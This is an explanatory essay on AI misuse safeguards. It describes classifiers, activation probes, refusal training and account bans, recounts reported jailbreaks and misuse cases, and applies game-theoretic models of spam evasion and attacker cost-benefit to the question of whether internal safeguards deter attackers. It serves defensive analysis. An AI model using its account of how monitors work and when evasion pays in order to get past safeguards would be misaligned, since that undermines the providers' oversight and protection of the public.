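# Does moving safeguards inside an AI model change the contest between attackers and defenders?

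## Where a safeguard can sit, and who is trying to get past it

AI safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping people do serious harm, such as writing ransomware or making a chemical weapon. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have long trained the models to decline dangerous requests and used separate programs to scan the text going in and coming out. More recently, they have also begun to monitor the model's internal state. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors of this sort that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini model, and Anthropic guards its Claude models in a similar way.

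Anyone who wants the forbidden help has to get past these safeguards, and an input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Developers close the jailbreaks they find and attackers look for new ones, much as email providers and spammers have done for decades. The newer safeguards rest on the hope that it is harder for an attacker to disguise what the model computes from a text than to reword the text. If that is right, the contest might change in kind, or it might just take more effort.

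### One request on its way through

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. If a user asks a hosted model for working ransomware, the provider handles the request from start to finish and can stop it at several points.

The input filter comes first. It is a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, and it labels each prompt harmful or harmless before the model answers. It has only the request to judge by, which is a handicap in computer security. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful prompts in this field look very much like the everyday requests of people defending their own systems.

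If the prompt gets through, the model may still decline, because its developer has trained it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, shows how well this training works without other safeguards. Testers sent the model single harmful requests, written without any sustained effort, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Its replies were harmless in 94.67% of cases through the bare programming interface, and in 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where the model also has standing instructions that include safety rules. The graders, who were strict by design, counted roughly one reply in twenty on the bare interface as harmful.

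A monitor can check the model's computation while the model processes the prompt and writes its reply. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and updates that list at each layer before it picks the next token. These numbers are called activations. They must contain information about what the text concerns, because the model uses them to pick the next token, but nobody designed them for people to read.

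A probe is a small classifier that extracts this information. Researchers run many harmful and harmless texts through the model, record the activations, and fit coefficients that separate the two groups. The simplest probe then computes σ(w·x + b). It multiplies each activation in the list x by its coefficient in w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation.

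Developers seldom let a probe alone decide what to block. On Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks like cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement, called a cascade, on a month of real Claude traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. In practice, then, developers choose between text filters alone and text filters with a probe in front of them, so the probe's value depends on what it adds to the filters.

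The output filter reads the reply as the model generates it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, because a reply can look harmless without the prompt. A user whose request is flagged may still get an answer, because on most of its interfaces Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

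The safeguards described so far work within one exchange. A provider can also review whole conversations afterwards, when it has more time and evidence. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate each conversation for misuse right after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5's ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Some business customers do not let Anthropic keep their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a product for these customers, now in public beta, that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

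The usual sanction is a ban. How well a ban works depends on how easily the person can open another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who worked through free accounts in 16 single-person organisations.

### False positives and grades of jailbreak

A detector can miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones. The share of harmless cases that it flags is its false-positive rate, and small differences in that rate matter a great deal because nearly everyone is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that ten conversations in a million come from people with seriously bad intentions. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 10,000 innocent conversations to catch at most those ten. At 0.05%, it flags about 500. Zhang and colleagues can accept 1% because their ratings only give a preliminary assessment after the reply, but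 a filter that interrupts people's work needs a far lower rate.

Even so, Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes to be harmless. These form a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, so that a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly releases little of use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such case. In June 2026, days after Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users until 1 July. In Anthropic's own tests, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. But in August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by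 about 85%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, though it still bars dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak, which reaches only into the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Defenders worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain.

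Researchers learn about all of these through red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to measure and improve its defences, but they define "universal" differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as success on a majority of the target questions in a domain, but their main test is stricter. It requires answers to all eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain. Counts from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

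Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they do. On the draft severity scale Anthropic has proposed, a jailbreak scores higher the further it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, the more tasks it works on, the less effort it needs and the easier it is to find. If it gives them nothing beyond those tools, it gets the lowest rating regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without anyone fixing it, because public tools have improved.

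### Two meanings of "inside"

People use "internal safeguard" for two different things. One is a probe, which reads the model's state without changing the model. The other is a method that changes the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next, so that the model itself resists misuse. Trained refusal is the familiar example, and developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Cunningham and colleagues mention two research methods, short-circuiting and latent adversarial training, that retrain a model using objectives defined on its internal state.

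*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, places data filtering and later training at the model level, and monitoring at the deployment level. Under that classification, a probe belongs with the text filters because it is part of the provider's serving software, even though it reads the model's internal activations. The provider can make it stricter for some customers than for others. Anthropic already varies safeguards between customers in this way. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to the Anthropic card, but the public gets Fable, with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations get Mythos, with some of those safeguards relaxed.

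A monitor on activations protects only a model that the defender runs. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy decides what software surrounds it. An attacker has no reason to add a monitor to their own copy. Resistance built into the weights is still present in the copy, but the attacker can retrain the model to try to remove it.

| Safeguard | What it works on | Kind | On a copy that the attacker runs |
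|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt | External | Absent |
| Trained refusal | The weights | Internal | Present, but open to retraining |
| Probe | The activations | Internal | Absent |
| Output filter | The reply, often with the prompt | External | Absent |
| Account enforcement | Conversations and accounts over time | Acts on the user | No account to close |

A case from Mali illustrates the last column. According to Anthropic, a subscriber there, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the design work. The ban did not affect the platform itself, which runs on local models on its owner's premises.

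### The attackers

Many of the people who try to jailbreak a model are probably just curious or want credit. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. For enthusiasts, any visible break is enough, and a harder target may be more attractive. What they publish is more dangerous than what they do with the model, because others can copy it. Paid red-teamers do similar work by agreement and report their findings to the developer.

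Criminals want money, so they need output that works and access that lasts. Anthropic describes hackers it suspects of ties to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. In several intrusions the hackers also stole companies' keys to AI models, and they used one stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks. When an attacker uses a stolen key, a ban falls on the victim's account. Criminals can also sell a stolen key or an account with a working jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is worth far more to such a seller than a narrow one, because every customer helps pay for the work of finding it.

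State-backed groups, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions appear in the same threat report. They can be patient, and many of them want months of engineering help. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. An attacker with such agents can respond to a new detection rule with very little effort.

A few attackers want to kill a great many people. Timm and colleagues note that models have already helped lone actors plan shootings and bombings. Someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon needs only a limited set of answers, but these must be correct and detailed enough to follow, and the person may not know enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon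 of this kind.

The threat report offers weak evidence that safeguards deter attackers. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's output), none of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos. Mythos has looser safeguards, but its absence is unsurprising because only users Anthropic trusts can access it. Fable is open to the public and launched with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied to a model, which may have sent attackers elsewhere. But Fable 5 was on general release for only about two months of the period, Anthropic chose which cases to present, and it might not have noticed an attacker who beat the safeguards.

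### Spam as the older case

The contest over spam has a much longer record. A spammer sends an offer to millions of addresses and makes money from the few people who respond. The email provider's filter scores each message and puts suspicious ones in a junk folder. If the filter is too strict, people lose real mail, so false positives limit this defender too. When the filter catches one wording, the spammer tries another. Because each side's best move depends on what the other does, researchers have studied both spam and payment fraud as games.

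The comparison with spam is imperfect, and one difference helps attackers while another helps defenders. A filter that stops 99% of messages can ruin a spammer, who needs volume, but only delay someone who needs one set of instructions and can keep trying. But a spammer writes the whole message out of the defender's sight, while a jailbreak has to work through a model that the defender runs. The defender can inspect that model's activations at every step, and email has no close counterpart to them.

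If a hosted model already has good text filters, does adding an internal safeguard change which attacks people attempt, who attempts them and what they target, or does it change only the resources an attack requires? The comparison keeps the false-positive rate the same, because any filter catches more attacks if it is allowed to block more. It also leaves the attackers' goals, budgets and other options unchanged.

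## Spam and fraud detection as a game

In game theory, a game has players, a set of moves for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. In the spam game, the email provider chooses how its filter scores messages, and the spammer chooses what to write. A player's best response is the move that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

Ordinary machine learning doesn't account for an opponent. A developer trains a classifier on old examples and assumes that new ones will look much the same. This assumption is reasonable for photographs of birds but not for spam, because spammers study the filter and change their messages to get past it.

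### The cheapest disguise

Researchers had long noticed that spammers adapt, but Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, were probably the first to model it systematically. Their provider uses a naive Bayes filter, the standard kind at the time. It learns from sorted mail how often each word turns up in spam and in honest messages, treats the words as independent, and adds up the evidence:

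score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | honest)]

The filter raises a message's score for words that are more common in spam and lowers it for words that are more common in legitimate mail. The provider blocks a message if its score is above a threshold, which depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to deliver spam. The experiments assigned a value of 1 to a correct verdict and −1 to a missed spam message. When blocking a legitimate message had a value of −10, the best filter blocked a message only if the odds that it was spam were above 5.5 to 1. When the value was −1,000, the odds had to be above 500 to 1.

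The sender can change the message, and each change has a price. Write W(x, x′) for the total price of turning message x into x′, and V for what the sender gains from delivery. The sender's best response is to look for the cheapest change that flips the verdict, and then to make it only if it is worth the price:

minimise W(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≤ threshold; send x′ if W(x, x′) < V, otherwise send x

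Finding the change that takes the least effort is hard in the worst case, because it includes the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most value into a limited space. But Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores and solved it in about half a second or less per email.

In an invented example used from here on, a filter blocks every message that scores above 0, and a sender's message scores 3. Each innocent word the sender adds lowers the score by 0.5 but also lowers the sender's payoff by 1, perhaps because it dilutes the sales pitch. Delivery is worth 10 to the sender. Adding six words brings the score down to 0, so the message gets through and the sender is 4 better off than if the filter had blocked it.

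A provider who knows the sender's prices can work backwards. For any innocent-looking message x′, the provider asks which spam messages would have x′ as their cheapest disguise, and adds up their probabilities:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) over every x that a spammer would turn into x′, plus P(x′ | spam) if a spammer would send x′ unchanged

The provider then uses P′ in place of the original probability. It now rates messages just under the spam threshold as more likely to be spam if they contain suspiciously many innocent words. It also rates some messages above the threshold as less likely to be spam, because a spammer could easily have disguised them and would have done so. The adjustment can therefore help the provider catch more spam while letting through some legitimate mail it would otherwise have blocked.

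Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They let simulated spammers add up to 20 words per message. With the penalty for blocking honest mail set at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammers did nothing and all 481 when they added words. The adjusted filter missed 93 when they added words, and it blocked no honest messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter, with the adjusted filter missing 164 spam messages and the ordinary one 408.

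These striking results come from simulated spammers that did exactly what the filter's designers expected, at exactly the costs they had assumed. The test shows how much a correct model of the attacker helps, but not how easy it is to get one.

The researchers also let both sides keep adapting, with the simplification that the spammers always treated the current filter as a naive Bayes one. In the word-adding version, the two sides never reached a stable state. Spammers added the words that looked most innocent, so those words became common in spam, and the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammers then dropped them, the words looked innocent again, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

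### Why commitment matters

The small example shows the same cycle. The provider can stop the sender by lowering the threshold to −2.5. The sender would then have to lower the score by 5.5, which takes eleven words. Those words would cost 11 and delivery is worth only 10, so the sender leaves the message unchanged. (Any threshold below −2 is enough, because at −2 the ten words needed would cost exactly what delivery is worth.) However, honest messages scoring between −2.5 and 0 now go to the junk folder.

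But once the sender stops adding words, the provider gains nothing by blocking those honest messages, because the undisguised spam scores 3 and a threshold of 0 would also catch it. The provider's best response is to go back to 0, which makes it worthwhile for the sender to add six words again.

To see what each side can achieve, suppose the provider loses 8 for each delivered spam message and 2 for the extra honest mail blocked at −2.5.

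| | Sender changes nothing | Sender adds six words |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | Provider 0, sender 0 | Provider −8, sender +4 |
| Threshold −2.5 | Provider −2, sender 0 | Provider −2, sender −6 |

(Eleven words would get past either threshold, but the sender would take a loss of 1, so the sender never adds that many.) A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If both players have to pick one move and stick to it, this game has no equilibrium, because in each of the four cells at least one player would gain by switching.

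One solution is for the provider to commit to a threshold in advance. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits first, expecting the follower's best response. A provider who commits to a threshold of 0 loses 8, because the sender will add six words, but one who commits to the stricter threshold of −2.5 loses only 2. The sender has to believe the commitment, though. The provider will want to break it as soon as it has worked, and a sender who expects that will keep trying disguises. Anthropic's safety margin around dangerous requests to Claude Fable 5 works like the stricter threshold and creates the same temptation to relax it, because users notice the harmless requests it blocks but nobody sees the attacks it deters.

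The other way out is to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a set of odds for choosing among moves, and the example has exactly one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The provider applies the strict threshold 40% of the time, and the sender adds words 25% of the time. Adding six words then gets the message delivered 60% of the time, which is worth 6 on average and costs 6, so the sender has no reason to prefer either move. With the lenient threshold, the provider loses 8 a quarter of the time, or 2 on average. It always loses 2 with the strict one, so it has no reason to prefer either threshold.

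If the provider randomises without committing to the odds, its average loss is 2, which is no better than permanently fixing the strict threshold. It does best by committing to apply the strict threshold slightly more than 40% of the time and letting the sender know this. Adding words then loses the sender money on average, so the sender stops. The provider incurs the loss from strictness only when it applies the strict threshold, so its average loss falls to about 0.8. The sender can know the odds but must not find out which threshold applies to a particular message.

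All of this depends on false positives harming the provider less than spam does. If blocking honest mail at a threshold of −2.5 reduced the provider's payoff by more than 8, the provider would keep the threshold at 0 whatever the sender did. The sender would then add six words every time and get the spam through, and this would be a stable equilibrium.

### Provider first, or both at once

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, built the commitment into a full-scale spam filter. The provider moves first and picks the weights w of a filter that gives message x the score w·x. The senders see the filter and replace each message xᵢ with a changed version zᵢ. With n messages, all equally important, the two sides want to minimise these costs:

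senders: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·zᵢ) + (ρ/n) Σ ½‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

provider: (1/n) Σ L(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The senders' loss ℓ rises with the score, because a high score means the provider will probably block the message. Their other term is a penalty for evasion, which grows with the square of the distance between the original and the changed message. A larger ρ makes this penalty heavier. The provider's loss L penalises wrong verdicts, where yᵢ indicates whether the message is spam, and the λ term penalises extreme weights.

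The provider's problem has one optimisation inside another. In the outer one, the provider chooses w to minimise its cost, and in the inner one, the senders choose the messages z that are their best response to w. If several responses are equally good for the senders, the provider plans for the one that is worst for itself. Such problems are very hard to solve in general, even when every formula in them is linear.

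Brückner and Scheffer avoid most of the difficulty by assuming that ℓ is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and that senders can reach any point in the space of features. The senders' best response is then to move each message in the direction opposite to the filter's weights. In the simplest version, where ℓ is just the score itself, every message moves to xᵢ − w/ρ, so its score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. The provider can substitute this response into the outer problem and solve a single optimisation. The result is a familiar classifier that requires a wider safety gap for spam than for honest mail. The gap is, in effect, the shifted threshold of the small example. It widens as messages become easier to change (smaller ρ) and disappears when they become too hard to change.

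In this simplest version, honest mail unrealistically changes as much as spam. Brückner and Scheffer also tried a loss that flattens out at low scores, so that people whose mail already gets through have little to gain from changing it. When the penalty for changing a message was small, the model's senders added about 15 words to the average spam message and removed about 18, but added and removed fewer than two in the average honest one.

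A year later, *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) kept these costs but had both sides choose at the same time, without seeing the other's move. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and unlike the small example, this game can have one in which neither side randomises. In the example, one more word can turn a blocked message into a delivered one. Here, a small change in the score changes each side's cost only a little, so the best responses also shift gradually, and there can be a pair of choices that are each the best response to the other.

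For the equilibrium to be unique, both sides' losses must be convex, smooth and equally curved, and the penalty for changing mail must be high enough for the filter's level of caution. In the equally weighted case, λ ≥ 1/ρ is enough. (The team had published a similar theorem in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof.) A plain verdict of blocked or delivered doesn't meet these conditions, so Brückner and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. Uniqueness matters because if there are two equilibria and each side plays its part in a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly. When the researchers violated the condition by a wide margin, some runs of their algorithms didn't converge, and others moved toward different equilibria.

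Both papers report tests on the same four email collections, the largest with 169,612 messages that an email service provider gathered between 2007 and 2010. The researchers trained each filter on 400 old messages and ran it on later mail in the order it arrived. This is better evidence than the 2004 experiment because real spammers wrote the later mail. The best Stackelberg filter significantly beat a standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. Against a Nash filter, it won 16 comparisons and lost 14.

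Modeling the sender improved accuracy, but the assumption about who moves first hardly affected it. The advantage of modeling the sender shrank as the training set grew, and it nearly vanished on a collection that covered only three months. Some of that advantage may therefore come from guarding against change of any kind rather than from predicting spammers correctly.

A spam filter designed to anticipate attacks can be less accurate when nobody attacks. Brückner and colleagues measured this loss with the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. On unaltered mail from the service provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 and its Nash counterpart 0.924. After simulated senders made their equilibrium changes, the scores were 0.912 and 0.925. The Nash filter thus scored 0.033 lower without an attack and 0.013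 higher under attack. The trade-off was much better on a collection of mailing-list messages, where the Nash filter scored 0.003 lower without an attack and 0.018 higher under attack.

### When honest people adapt too

People other than spammers also adjust to classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of a school that has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with unread books. In the general version, there are two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels inputs +1 ("accept") or −1 ("reject"). Contestant sees f and changes each input x to Δ(x), at a cost c. The true label of the original input is h(x).

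Jury's payoff: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Contestant's payoff: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Contestant gains 2 when its classification changes from −1 to +1, so it changes a rejected input only if the change costs less than 2. Hardt and colleagues show that the solution is simple when each input x has a value g(x) and changing x to y costs the increase in that value, max{0, g(y) − g(x)}. Jury can then do no better than to accept every input whose value is above some threshold, and should set the threshold assuming that everyone within 2 of it will change their input to reach it.

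Suppose that a school place is worth the price of 50 books to a family, and that the school wants to admit pupils whose families own more than 100 books. The school should announce a requirement of 150. Families with more than 100 books will buy the rest, families with fewer will find it too expensive, and the school will admit exactly the pupils it wanted.

In the email example, a sender will add at most ten words, which lower the score by 5. A threshold of −2.5 stops the message that scores 3, even with all ten words added, but a message that scores 1 needs only seven words to get through. To stop every message that would score above 0 undisguised, the provider would have to lower the threshold by 5, from 0 to −5.

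In the school's case the shift doesn't reduce accuracy, because the deserving families also adapt. They have to buy the books, but Jury's payoff doesn't include that cost. Most honest people don't pad their emails to get past a filter, so the email provider blocks more honest mail each time it lowers its cutoff. Users of an AI model are probably somewhere in between. Some will reword a harmless request after a refusal, and others will give up or go to a competitor.

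The neat solution also depends on the form of the costs. If the costs are arbitrary, even finding a classifier close to the best one is computationally intractable in general. Hardt and colleagues still got good results with a rough guess at the costs. Using data on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, they based the cost of each change on the revenue a spammer would lose by making it, for example by removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were considerably off and there was only a little gaming.

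### Attackers who settle for less

So far, attackers have evaded the filter by spending resources on a disguise. They can also attack less aggressively, for example by making smaller purchases with a stolen card or posting less often from a fake account. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models this trade-off between the strength of an attack and the risk of detection. With probability p, an attacker is present and chooses an attack v, which brings a reward R(v). Otherwise, an ordinary user is present and behaves at random, with probability N(v) of doing something that looks like v. The defender chooses a classifier at the same time as the attacker chooses v.

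attacker's payoff: R(v) − d if the classifier flags v, and R(v) if it doesn't

defender's payoff: minus the attacker's payoff, minus [(1 − p)/p] · a · (share of ordinary behaviour that the classifier flags)

Here d is the attacker's loss from being detected, such as the income a closed account would have earned, and a is the loss from a false alarm.

In most cases of interest, this game has no equilibrium without randomisation, for the same reason as in the email example. An attacker who could predict the defender's rule would choose an attack just outside it, and a defender who could predict that choice would change the rule to catch it. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the defender loses nothing by considering only rules of the form "flag everything that would earn an attacker at least t", with t drawn at random. With 20 possible attacks, this reduces the options from more than a million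 classifiers to 21 threshold rules.

The odds follow from making each side indifferent. Over the range of attacks in use, moving up from one reward level to the next must raise the probability of detection by the extra reward divided by d. If a closed account costs a fraudster 5, an attack that earns 1 more has to carry 20 percentage points more risk. The attacker, for their part, picks most of the attacks in that range with probability

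[(1 − p)/p] · (a/d) · N(v)

and so imitates ordinary users, but only in the kinds of behaviour that pay best. At this rate, catching attackers is worth exactly as much to the defender as the false alarms cost.

Dritsoula and colleagues also prove that the defender's equilibrium odds guarantee the best worst-case result. Whatever the attacker does, the defender won't do worse on average than in equilibrium. The defender would therefore gain nothing by announcing the odds in advance, although commitment helped the provider considerably in the email example. There, adding words to disguise spam hurts the spammer without helping the provider, so the provider gains by making disguises unprofitable in advance. In this game, the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, apart from false alarms, because an attacker who holds back to avoid detection also does less damage, and the defender gains what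 the attacker gives up.

Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited by its assumption that the attacker keeps the reward even when the classifier flags the attack. That is plausible for fake news or a malicious app, which can do harm before anyone takes it down, but a spammer gets nothing from a message that goes straight to the junk folder. For the same reason, the model is a better fit for an AI provider that reviews conversations afterwards and closes accounts than for a filter that stops the reply.

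### What the models assume about attackers

| Model | Order of moves | What the attacker knows | What evasion costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Filter, attacker, adjusted filter | The original filter and all payoffs, but not that the provider will adjust | A set price for each changed feature |
| Brückner and Scheffer | Provider first | The finished filter | The squared distance from the original message |
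| Brückner and colleagues | Both at once | Both sides' costs, but not the chosen filter | The squared distance from the original message |
| Hardt and colleagues | Jury first | The published classifier | A known price for each change |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | Both at once | All payoffs and how ordinary users behave, but not the threshold drawn | A smaller reward |

Critics have objected most to the 2004 model's assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call this unrealistic and study attackers who have to learn about the classifier by querying it. Dalvi and colleagues had conceded that neither side is likely to know all of the other's parameters, but thought that each could make a rough guess. Brückner and colleagues consider it pessimistic in most cases to assume full disclosure, since email services and card companies don't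 publish their defences.

Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, consider secrecy a weak protection, because details leak and outsiders can often reconstruct a classifier from its outputs. A defender who has to guess how much attackers know is probably safer overestimating it when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. For ordinary spam, however, a defender who overestimates attackers also blocks more honest mail, which may well do more harm than the spam.

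The simultaneous game assumes that the attacker chooses without knowing the filter. Brückner and Scheffer warn that playing a Nash strategy may be a mistake if the attacker can test messages against the filter before sending them. It may also be a mistake if the attacker behaves irrationally or the game has more than one equilibrium. Their Stackelberg version doesn't require secrecy or a unique equilibrium, but it still assumes that the attacker rationally minimises costs.

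The papers also disagree about what attackers want. Much of the earlier work assumed a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's only aim is to hurt the defender. Brückner and Scheffer reject this as too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit and doesn't care about the provider's error rate. Hardt and colleagues make a similar criticism and apply it to the 2004 model, which seems unfair because that model gives each player separate payoffs. The objection is sound for profit-seeking criminals who misuse AI models, but the zero-sum assumption is probably close to the truth for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

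Dritsoula and colleagues also criticize the 2004 analysis for letting each side adapt only once, so that it finds a best response and not an equilibrium. They object that the filters in both Brückner papers have a mathematical form fixed beforehand, whereas the right form depends on what the attacker finds rewarding. Their own game allows for only one kind of attacker, however, and they say that two or more would change it significantly. The Brückner papers go further and merge all senders, honest and criminal, into a single player. An AI provider faces hobbyists, thieves and spies at once, and a threshold that deters one of them may hardly affect another.

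None of these critics disputes that evasion burdens the attacker, but every model needs an estimate of how much, which is hard to get. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ, which represents how reluctant senders are to change their mail, by checking which value worked best on slightly newer messages. The choice of ρ made almost no difference on those messages but mattered a good deal on later mail, so they settled on fixed values that had generally done well. Email providers can at least base their guesses on years of real spam. For an AI model's activations, the corresponding number is how much an attacker must spend or give up to make a harmful request look harmless inside the model, and the case for internal safeguards depends on that number being high.

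## When a higher cost of attack changes what attackers do

In the email example, delivering a message is worth 10 to the sender, each innocent word costs 1, and adding six of them gets the message past a threshold of 0. If the cost per word rises to 1.5, the six words cost 9 and the sender's profit falls from 4 to 1, but the sender still adds them and the spam still arrives. If the cost rises to 2, the six words cost 12 and the sender stops adding them. The recipient notices no difference until the cost per word passes about 1.67, the point at which six words cost as much as delivery is worth.

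Similarly, attackers may carry on as before even if safeguards inside an AI model greatly raise the cost of evasion. Whether they do depends on how much they stand to gain, how often they must bear that cost and whether they can share it with others.

### Three outcomes

When a model becomes harder to break, attackers may simply spend more money or time to carry out the same attacks and get the same help.

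The group of attackers may also change. People with little to gain don't try, leaving a smaller group that is probably richer, more skilled or better connected.

Finally, an attacker may leave the model, either by giving up the plan (exit) or by moving to another model, method or victim (displacement). A provider can see from its own records who still attacks it, but not whether someone who disappeared has given up or gone to a competitor.

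An outcome counts as changed here only if different attackers take part, or if attackers give up or move elsewhere. A higher cost of attack can also produce a new equilibrium in a smaller way. In Brückner and Scheffer's spam model, for example, a heavier penalty for changing messages makes every sender change them slightly less. If shifts like this counted, nearly every safeguard would change the outcome, and the question would have the same answer for all of them. A higher cost doesn't always produce a new equilibrium, however, because a player's payoff can fall while both sides' strategies stay the same. A sender who faces a fixed threshold of 0 makes the same move whether a word costs 1 or 1.5.

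Making attacks harder helps victims only if it reduces the number of attackers or leads some to quit. A better objection is that it has some value even if it stops nobody, because attackers who use more resources on one attack have fewer for the next, and delay gives the provider time to fix the weakness and the police time to make an arrest. If these things happen, though, they also lead to fewer attackers or to attackers quitting.

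### When an attack is worth making

An attacker goes ahead if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

n·v·(1 − t) > F/k + n·c + p·L

On the left, n is the number of times the attacker uses a jailbreak before the provider fixes the weakness, and v is the value of a full answer. The jailbreak lowers the answer's quality by a fraction t, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. On the right, F is the cost of finding the jailbreak, and k is the number of people who share that cost. Each use costs c, and with probability p the attacker gets caught and loses L.

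Security economists have used similar conditions for a long time. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, calculated what a thief would pay for an unreported flaw in software that many organisations use. Each theft has a probability d of revealing the flaw, after which the maker patches it. The thief can therefore expect 1/d thefts in total, and

value of the flaw = (expected loot per theft − expected penalty per theft) / d

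As an illustration, if each theft brings an expected $800 in loot and $200 in penalties, and d is 5%, the flaw is worth $12,000. Theft loses money if finding the flaw costs more than that. Doubling d to 10% halves the flaw's value to $6,000, although each theft is as profitable as before. In the entry condition, n corresponds to 1/d. Schechter and Smith count the penalty once per theft, while p·L includes it once for the whole campaign, which better fits a ban or an arrest that ends the campaign.

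Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies the same reasoning to online crime. The attacker's average gain has to include failed attempts, and the costs have to include finding victims and turning access into money. Herley concludes that most things people own online escape attack because they aren't worth targeting, not because they are well protected. By the same logic, v for ransomware code is what a criminal can earn with it beyond what they could have earned with the next best source of help, rather than the code's price.

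Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could estimate the risk from novices trying to cause large-scale harm, and they measure cost in time. Their formula for the effect of safeguards is

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of dangerous requests, Q is how many of them a person would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The function p gives the chance of success after a given time. If someone needs 100 answers at five a day and evasion takes 40 days, their chance of success after 60 days is what it would have been after 20 days without safeguards. Many people will have given up before day 60. To estimate how many, the developer asks experts how long such people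 would keep trying, and measures E(r) by timing paid red-teamers and counting account bans as extra time.

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, so in their model safeguards never deter anyone from starting and help only when attackers run out of time. That assumption probably understates deterrence, because some people will hear that an AI model is hard to break and decide not to try.

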